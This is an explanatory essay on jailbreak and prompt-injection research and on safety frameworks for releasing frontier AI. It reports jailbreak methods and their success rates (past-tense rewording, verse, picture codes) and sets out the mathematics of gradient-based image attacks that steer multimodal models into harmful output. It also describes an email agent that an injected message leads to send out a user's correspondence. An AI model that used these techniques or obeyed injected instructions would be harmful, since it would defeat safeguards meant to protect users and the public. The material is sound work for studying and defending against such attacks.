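# Adversarial robustness as a condition for releasing frontier AI, and how images, sound and reasoning widen the attack surface

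## What adversarial inputs are and how a deployed model can be attacked

Companies that offer AI chat models to the public train them to refuse requests for seriously harmful help. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but it explained when asked how people had made them in the past. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested the same change of tense on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests when asked directly, 57% after one rewording into the past tense, and 88% with up to 20 rewordings per request.

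An adversarial input is one designed to make a model respond in a way its developer did not intend, such as a request reworded for that purpose. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. This differs from ordinary reliability. A model that fails on one question in a million is reliable for the general public, who will seldom ask that question, but it may still be fragile against someone who searches for it.

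The change of tense is also a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards to obtain help it should refuse. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse, including refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, though tests differ in the exact threshold and people use the word loosely. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 harmful requests, both in prose and in verse versions written by a model. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for prose to 43% for verse. For verse, the share was 72% among models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 5% among those from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, so the word "universal"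 fits the first result but not the second.

### From altered photographs to jailbreaks

Researchers first found the problem in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched by computer for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but the network labelled a whole series of them as ostriches. On handwritten digits, such changes cut a network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise more than ten times as strong left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly legible. Random changes seldom hit the weak spots that a deliberate search finds easily. Some altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to make them, an effect called transfer, with error rates from 2%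 to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple cause. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε in the direction that pushes the sum the wrong way, the sum moves by about ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift in any one pixel stays invisible while the total grows with the number of pixels. A fast attack built on this idea made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, and training on such images cut the error to 17.9%. The attack remains useful, but later work has challenged the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack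 than in random directions, which contradicts the argument's main assumption, and theorists were still working on the question in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already used the word "universal" for a single faint pattern that changes the label of most photographs it is added to.

From 2022 on, attackers turned to chat models, and their goal shifted from causing a wrong label to getting help the model is supposed to refuse. They could also change the input more freely. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) formally defines an adversarial input as an ordinary input plus a change δ, which typically has to stay below a fixed size. Someone typing to a chat model has no such limit and can rewrite the whole request, as long as the model can still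 interpret it.

Developers have fixed many early weaknesses, but attackers have found others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that strings of characters computed on another model worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on the later GPT-4o. By the same judge, rewording requests in the past tense worked for 65% on GPT-4o. Two years later, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fewer than 0.2% of the nearly 47,000 attempts on each model succeeded. Developers have also begun to treat such weaknesses as security flaws. In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and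 adversarial inputs among them.

### Who attacks, who bears the harm, and through which channel

A model can behave harmfully without an attacker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to clean up a desktop. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, follows common usage in classing such accidents as safety problems and deliberately provoked failures as security problems, but adds that the boundary is blurry. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to try again with more pressure, as attackers do.

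A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those with higher authority. A business that builds a product on a model usually gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which outrank what a customer types. A customer who types a command to disregard them is attempting a direct prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the instruction sits in third-party content that the model reads while working. In Rescorla's example, an email agent summarises a malicious email, which causes the agent to send the user's correspondence to someone else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes the underlying weakness as data and instructions reaching a language model through the same channel. The model has to infer from the text which is which.

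| | Who causes it | Who typically bears the harm | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | Nobody on purpose | The user | Ordinary requests and documents |
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation | The user's own messages, pictures or speech |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The business that runs the product | The user's messages, set against the system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user | Web pages, emails, files, results from tools |

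The categories overlap. A user who overrides a system prompt to obtain forbidden material has carried out both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. Sources also define "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, so two figures for it may refer to different kinds of attack.

The choice of defence depends most on whether the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, or the victim, as in an indirect injection. OpenAI has its agents ask the user for confirmation before consequential actions. This can stop an injected command but is useless against a jailbreak, because the user wants the harmful result. Even against injections, it depends on the user noticing something odd, which may be getting harder. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks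 increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of deception to manipulate people.

### The chain from input to review

A deployed system consists of more than a model. Typically, an input filter first checks the user's message. This filter is often a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that determines whether to block an input or output. If the message passes, the system combines it with the system prompt and the earlier conversation and sends everything to the main model. The main model may answer immediately, or it may use retrieved documents and tools such as a browser, a calendar or a mail program.

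Rescorla describes tool use as a loop. Software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with structured text that names one of them. The software runs that tool and returns the result to the model, without notifying the user, and the loop continues until the model writes an ordinary reply. An output filter can check that reply before the user sees it. Later, the developer can review traffic records for patterns that aren't visible in any single message.

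An attacker can enter this chain at several points. The attack surface is all the channels through which an attacker can place input that affects the model. The most obvious channel is the user's message. A multimodal model takes in more than text, so the message may include pictures or sound, and safeguards that hold for text may be weaker for these inputs. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 40.9% of requests written in a code of picture symbols, compared with 10.7% in an equivalent text code.

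An input filter that reads only the user's message never checks retrieved documents and tool results, which enter after it. An output filter that reads only the final reply is too late to stop a harmful tool call, such as sending an email to the wrong person, because the call is carried out before the reply is written.

Adding defenses to the chain helps less if the same trick defeats several of them. The input filter on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions, even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not tried to get around it. Attackers can avoid the chain entirely if a model is open-weight, which means its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Rescorla points out that they can then leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

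### Describing the attacker

Whether a system counts as robust depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model describes that attacker's goal, access, knowledge and attack budget.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker may have: disrupting a service, making it produce what the attacker wants instead of what its owner intended, extracting private information, and enabling misuse. Jailbreaks serve the last goal, while an indirect prompt injection can serve any of the other three. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers, others control a web page or document that the model will read, and others control the weights themselves. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know the system in full, to "black-box" attackers, who know almost nothing about its inside. An attacker who holds the weights can calculate which change to an input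 will do most to produce the desired output. One who can only send queries has to experiment, or build the attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of multimodal models, of which 36 assumed a black-box attacker, 16 a white-box one and 4 something in between; the other 9 mixed these assumptions.

The attack budget is the attempts, time, money or computation an attacker may use, and it is the part that readers of test results most easily overlook. Bisconti and colleagues allowed their attacker a single text message, with no follow-up. Franco also used only queries, but in some runs let a second AI model read each answer and rewrite the request in response. That is an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence and adjusted to its responses. Both studies count as black-box.

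Franco's results show that attacks tend to succeed more often when the attacker puts in more effort. Against Opus 4.8, fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts, a single persuasive rewording in 3.0%, and adaptive search in 8.5%. For Fable 5, the rates were 0.04%, 0.4% and 5.0%. A developer that tested Opus 4.8 only with fixed disguises would have measured a success rate one-fiftieth of what adaptive search achieved. The extra effort of a search helped less against the newer Fable 5.1, where a single persuasive rewording worked in 7.6% of attempts and adaptive search in 8.8%. All these rates are for models without the filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would lower them.

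### Success rates and repeated attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or harmful requests for which the attack works. The choice makes a large difference. On GPT-4o, the same attack worked for 57% of the requests with one attempt at each, and for 88% of them with up to 20. The definition of an attempt also varies, since one attempt in Franco's adaptive search covers several rounds of rewriting.

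The measured success rate also depends on the judge, which in large tests is usually another AI model. The 88% figure comes from using GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama-3 70B, the figure for the same attack was 65%. Franco used five judges and required at least four to agree, which gave 5.8% for Opus 4.8 across persuasion and adaptive search combined. Requiring only one vote would have given 10.4%, and requiring all five would have given 1.4%.

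A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 100 this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
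|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By the same formula, a developer who wants to limit an attacker with 100 attempts to a 1% chance of success must keep the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%, or one in ten thousand.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong. In the past-tense experiment, a 57% success rate per attempt should have made success almost certain within 20 attempts, but the measured figure was 88%. This is probably because some requests get through on almost every try while others almost never do, and repetition does little for the second kind. When p is an average over such a mixture, the formula overstates the attacker's chances. It can also understate them, because an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and may do better on later tries.

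Developers can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, monitoring that blocks an attacker after 10 attempts cuts the overall chance of success from 63% (over 100 attempts) to about 10%, with no change to the model. This holds only if the attacker cannot return under another identity.

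## Why the required robustness rises with capability

The acceptable success rate for attacks on a model depends on what a successful attack gives the attacker. Instructions for a Molotov cocktail add little to what a search engine finds in seconds, but a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in hospital software adds far more. A success rate that was tolerable for a weak model may therefore be too high for a strong one.

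Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic would hold back its newest model for at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind such decisions has three premises and a conclusion:

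1. The model can give real help with grave harm.
2. Some users will seek that help.
3. Only the safeguards keep it from them.
4. The safeguards must therefore withstand deliberate attack.

A model gives real help only if the user couldn't get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves special rules for models that add more danger than existing tools such as search engines, and for severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Many jailbreak demonstrations fall well short of this, but in cybersecurity the strongest models now plausibly meet the test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step.

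The second premise does not require many bad actors. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million wants to cause mass harm, that is 100 people.

As for the third premise, refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its abilities in place. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without the strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Someone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have roughly the equivalent of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers.

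A developer can also protect the public by not giving it access to the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The argument therefore makes robustness a condition for public access, and does not cover whether anyone should build such a model.

### Expected harm

A simple formula shows how much robustness the argument demands:

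expected harm = N × p × h

The expected harm from misuse over some period is N × p × h, where N is the number of attempts, p is the success rate per attempt, and h is the average harm per success beyond what the attacker would have achieved without the model. If a new model raises h tenfold while N stays the same, p has to fall to a tenth of its old value to keep expected harm constant. A more useful model may also attract more attackers. If N triples as well, p has to fall to a thirtieth of its old value.

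| | Attempts | Success rate | Added harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| New model, same safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| New model, better safeguards | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with more attackers | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 30 |
| Safeguards improved again | 3,000 | 0.033% | 10 | 10 |

Constant expected harm is only a reference point. A developer that considers the old level of harm too high needs a larger cut, and one that expects great benefits from the new model may settle for a smaller one.

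The formula counts every success as a separate harm. This suits a crime like fraud, where ten successes do about ten times the damage of one. It works much less well when an attacker needs to succeed only once, because the risk then depends on the chance of at least one success. Over 1,000 independent attempts, cutting p tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers that chance only from nearly 100% to 63%. Lowering it to 10% requires cutting p almost a hundredfold. Offsetting a tenfold rise in harm from a persistent attacker can therefore require cutting p by much more than tenfold.

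Attackers also share what they find. Suppose 1,000 people each try once, with a 0.1% chance of success, so that one is expected to succeed. A 1% chance that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that works for all 1,000 adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected successes, so most of the risk comes from this unlikely event. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its scenarios for biological and similar weapons involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model.

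Nobody has reliable numbers for h. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can estimate risks from records of component failures, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative. Developers therefore use a cruder, two-step procedure. They first ask whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. If it has, they ask whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

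### What three developers' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets such thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the formula. A model crosses the framework's first cyber threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", as quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Under the September 2025 version, when a model crosses a threshold of this kind, the company must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case must cover how well the safeguards hold up under testing, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release.

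The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. Resistance to jailbreaks is one of several grounds on which OpenAI may judge the risk of misuse acceptable; others are monitoring and limiting access to trusted users. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

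Anthropic's policy, whose current version took effect in July 2026, explains most clearly how the required robustness rises. It describes the attacker that safeguards should be able to stop at each level of capability. It also separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans.

| What the model can do | Whom the safeguards should stop (recommendation to the industry) | Anthropic's own plan |
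|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams | Keep or improve its current protections: classifiers, access controls, attack testing, rewards for reported jailbreaks |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded and well-staffed groups | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
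| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, for example in AI itself | Any user, including those backed by leading states, and the company's own staff | Find jailbreaks internally better than its outside testers do, along with stronger security and internal monitoring |

Between the first two levels, the requirements in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry (middle column) rise much more steeply than those in its own plan (right-hand column). For models that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced groups be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Its own plan promises only protections as strong as before, applied to more uses. The company says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

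Anthropic has made progress on its plan for the third level. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme do. The company set this goal because it thought it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than those outsiders, including state-sponsored teams. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April.

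Anthropic's policy sets no maximum acceptable success rate for attacks. It calls for "a strong argument" that the safeguards are hard to get around, on the grounds that a fixed list of controls would be too rigid. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough.

Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the Forum's February 2026 survey still listed one. The company's tight restrictions on hacking therefore come from decisions outside the threshold system. According to the survey, companies commonly set cyber thresholds at two points, when a model can significantly help people with little expertise and when it can carry out attacks from start to finish without human intervention, but they have not agreed on what "significant" means.

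### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, to the public on 3 September 2026. The company could still release the model at that level because reaching a threshold in these frameworks triggers stronger safeguards and a decision about whether they suffice.

The first safeguards applied inside the company, because OpenAI's framework required protection even for internal use, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored every run in which the model used tools, kept staff on call who could stop a run, and required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it. OpenAI required work that did not meet these conditions to pause. It had begun tightening its controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform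 for sharing AI models. Many of these measures protect against theft or harmful actions by the model itself, so they do little to make the model resist jailbreaks.

For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra further against jailbreaks and extended its monitoring for harmful actions to all outside tool use. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This lowers p for the people most likely to be attackers while preserving more of the model's usefulness for other users. It works only if the flagging is accurate, and a new attacker starts unflagged.

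OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is hard to conclude from this that Astra is robust enough, for two reasons. First, the published jailbreak tests attack the main model without the classifiers that surround it in the finished product, so they measure only one of several layers. Second, a better score is sufficient only if p has fallen by at least as much as N × h has risen. A model that can break into many well-protected systems unaided may well cause more than ten times the harm per successful jailbreak, and nobody has measured the increase.

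### What the law demands

Developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but such frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI.

Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's AI Act legally requires adversarial testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, though the Act doesn't define what counts as passing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, which mainly concerns theft and tampering. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict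 their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines is still bound by the AI Act and has to show compliance in some other way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding too, but mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also follow the framework, so a promise about jailbreak testing becomes enforceable once a company includes it, but promises made elsewhere aren't automatically covered. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so California may not be able to enforce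 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Testing by the US federal government before release is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the government restricted Fable 5 days after its release, so developers have reason to treat the testing as more than optional.

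### Attackers can switch to another model

Making a model robust may prevent little harm if attackers can use a less protected one. Safeguards vary widely between developers, as the poetry experiment by Bisconti and colleagues showed, and attackers can remove them altogether from an open-weight model. The formula accounts for this through h, the harm beyond what the attacker could have done anyway. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, h is close to zero and extra robustness prevents almost no harm.

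The usual reply is that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so robustness on the leading models gives defenders time. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to become more common within six to 12 months. How much that delay helps depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws, and a repaired flaw stays closed to later attackers. Defences against a new biological weapon would probably take longer to build, so the same delay would help less.

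The objection also affects what developers promise. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two baselines for judging risk. With a fixed baseline, developers compare a model with the world at some past date, which keeps the standard steady but can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. With a marginal baseline, they compare the model with whatever else is available now. This can lead to "risk creep", in which each release raises the accepted level of risk and makes the next release look harmless.

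Anthropic has moved some way towards the marginal view. According to GovAI, its first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy still requires the board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this comparison with other developers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 likewise allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and remained more protective than the rival.

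This objection is strong against spending heavily to protect abilities that anyone can already download. It is much weaker for a model that leads the field, and developers apply their strictest thresholds to such models. Even for these models, the benefit of robustness shrinks as other models catch up.

### Safeguards get in the way of defenders

A developer could reduce attackers' success rate to zero by making the model refuse every request, but the formula counts only harm and so ignores the loss of legitimate uses. This problem is clearest in security work, where defenders often have to find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited, as an attacker would, before they can repair it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. This may deprive law-abiding defenders of the best tool while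 attackers switch to others.

Developers have responded by offering fewer restrictions to people they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Individuals can apply, and the company aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each.
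- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight operations. Organisations can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each one together with the US government.

Every tier prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

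Checking users in this way reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Approved users may still have legitimate work blocked, and reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Independent researchers cannot apply for the tier that covers attack tools. Small testing firms without a recognised accreditation need a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

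The checks also make approved accounts a target, because someone who steals one gets a model with weaker safeguards and needs no jailbreak. Anthropic therefore requires strong login protection and frequent replacement of access keys, and it retains most participants' data so that it can look for misuse. For these users, preventing misuse depends less on the model's robustness and more on the security of their accounts.

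### Developers judge their own work

In all three frameworks, the company that profits from a release also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Since the standards are mostly qualitative, a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that a mediocre argument is a strong one.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a product even when doing so hurts its own interests. Under the company's policy, a third party also checks about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. Outside experts must review the substance of a risk report if it covers models at the research-automation threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the company's independent trust requests a review. Reviewers normally publish their findings, although a review requested by the trust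 may stay private. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to that of employees. This should make weak arguments easier to spot, but the company still makes the final decision.

Amodei, who makes that decision at Anthropic with the Responsible Scaling Officer, has asked for legal limits on it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. In a June 2026 essay, he compared frontier models to airliners and argued that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. None of the laws described above requires a regulator's approval before release, although the European Commission can restrict a model afterwards.

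## Computed changes to pixels and sound that steer a model

Frontier models increasingly take in images and sound as well as text, so safeguards must also withstand attacks through these channels to be good enough for release. An attacker can put a readable request in a picture, or compute tiny changes to the pixels or the sound wave, as Szegedy and colleagues did with photographs in 2013. Their changes could only alter the label given to a photograph, but in a model that writes text, such changes can determine what it writes.

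### How pictures and sound reach a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Everything it does afterwards is arithmetic on these vectors. To make such a model accept pictures, developers have to turn pixels into vectors of the same kind. OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 does this, but Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the design of several open models:

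1. A vision encoder, a network trained beforehand on pictures, turns the pixels into vectors that summarise what the picture shows.
2. A projection layer converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for text tokens.
3. The language model takes the picture's vectors together with those of the text and writes its answer, one token at a time.

In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, one picture takes up as much of the input as 32 text tokens (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*). Sound enters a model in a similar way. VideoLLaMA2, an open model that takes in video with its soundtrack, converts the sound wave into the strengths of 128 frequency bands. An audio encoder and a projection layer then turn these into vectors that join those of the video and the text.

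This design helps attackers in several ways. According to Jain and colleagues, developers often reuse encoders trained on pictures or sound alone, and the multimodal model inherits their weaknesses. Pictures also let an attacker feed the language model vectors that match no word, since slight changes to a picture shift its vectors slightly, whereas typed text can only produce vectors in the model's vocabulary. Refusal training may never have covered such inputs. MiniGPT-4, for example, attaches its encoder to an unchanged language model, Vicuna, which had learned to refuse harmful requests using only text conversations.

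### Following the gradient

Suppose that an attacker wants a model to answer a request q with a particular text y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The attacker can change the picture x, which is a list of pixel values. The usual objective is to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(x) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token of the wanted answer, given the picture, the request and the earlier tokens of that answer. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely. If the answer has ten tokens with a probability of 10% each, the loss is about 23, and the model would write the whole answer once in ten billion tries. If the attacker raises each probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 1 and the model writes the answer in 35% of tries. Carlini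 and colleagues found that a model that begins its reply harmfully tends to continue that way, so the attacker only needs to target the opening words of a harmful answer.

To reduce the loss, the attacker uses its gradient, ∇L(x). This is a list with one number for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Every operation between the pixels and the output probabilities is smooth enough for software to compute the whole list in one backward pass through the model, which costs only a few times as much as running the model once. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, then repeats this update:

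x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵏ⁾ − η ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

The attacker shifts every pixel value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, with η setting the size of the step. The operation Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. This is the "projection" in the method's name, and it is unrelated to the projection layer. If the attacker allows changes of up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value that started at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If an update would take it to 111, Π sets it to 108.

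Pixel values in a stored picture are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that an attacker can calculate with fractions and round at the end. Text has no such small steps. The gradient may indicate that a token's vector should move slightly in a certain direction, but usually no token has a vector there, and switching to the nearest token may make the loss worse. Attackers who work with text therefore have to try many replacement tokens.

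### The size of the search space

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, three per pixel. If an attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, each has 17 possible settings, or fewer if it started close to 0 or 255. This gives about 17^150,528 variants of the picture, or roughly 10^185,000. An attacker who instead adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 to a text has 100,000^20 = 10^100 possibilities.

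The difference does not prove that pictures are easier to attack. A text of 37,000 tokens from the same vocabulary also has about 10^185,000 variants, and many models accept texts that long. The count also doesn't show how many variants would change a model's output. Random changes seldom fool a network, so an attacker who picked variants at random would rarely succeed, even in the larger space.

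Carlini and colleagues tested how often text attacks find an input that is already known to work. They first tried huge numbers of short token sequences on GPT-2, an old and small language model, until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely next token. They then gave the same task to two of the best text attacks of the time. One succeeded in 11% of cases and the other in 3%, although a solution existed every time. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens, their success rates rose only to 31% and 10%. A failed text attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

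The gradient lets an attacker search the large space of possible pictures because it gives the best direction for changing all the pixel values at once. The large number of values then helps the attacker, because many tiny shifts in the right direction add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. Without the gradient, the attacker could nudge each value in turn and watch the effect, but a single update would take 150,529 runs of the model.

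Qi and colleagues compared image and text searches on MiniGPT-4 by minimising the same loss with a picture and with 32 text tokens, which take up as much of the model's input as the picture. The text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the image search, even when the image search could change each pixel value by only 16 steps. They say better methods for text might narrow the gap.

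### Attacks on open models in 2023

Carlini and colleagues tried to make models write specific abusive words in reply to harmless conversations. Against Vicuna, text attacks with up to 30 tokens succeeded at most 8% of the time. Computed images succeeded every time on all four versions of open multimodal models they tested, including two versions of MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. The bar for success was low, since a reply only had to contain the chosen words somewhere. The models were also too weak to be of much use to a criminal. One agreed to explain how to get away with murder but gave poor advice.

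Qi and colleagues found that one picture can make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They computed a picture that made MiniGPT-4 more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They then paired the same picture with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and judged them by hand. The model complied more often in all four categories of request, including two that the 66 sentences did not cover, disinformation and violence.

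| Input alongside the request | Abuse of social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26% | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| Computed picture, up to 16 steps per value | 62% | 59% | 80% | 50% |
| Computed picture, no limit | 79% | 91% | 84% | 63% |
| Computed text, no limit | 59% | 69% | 24% | 27% |

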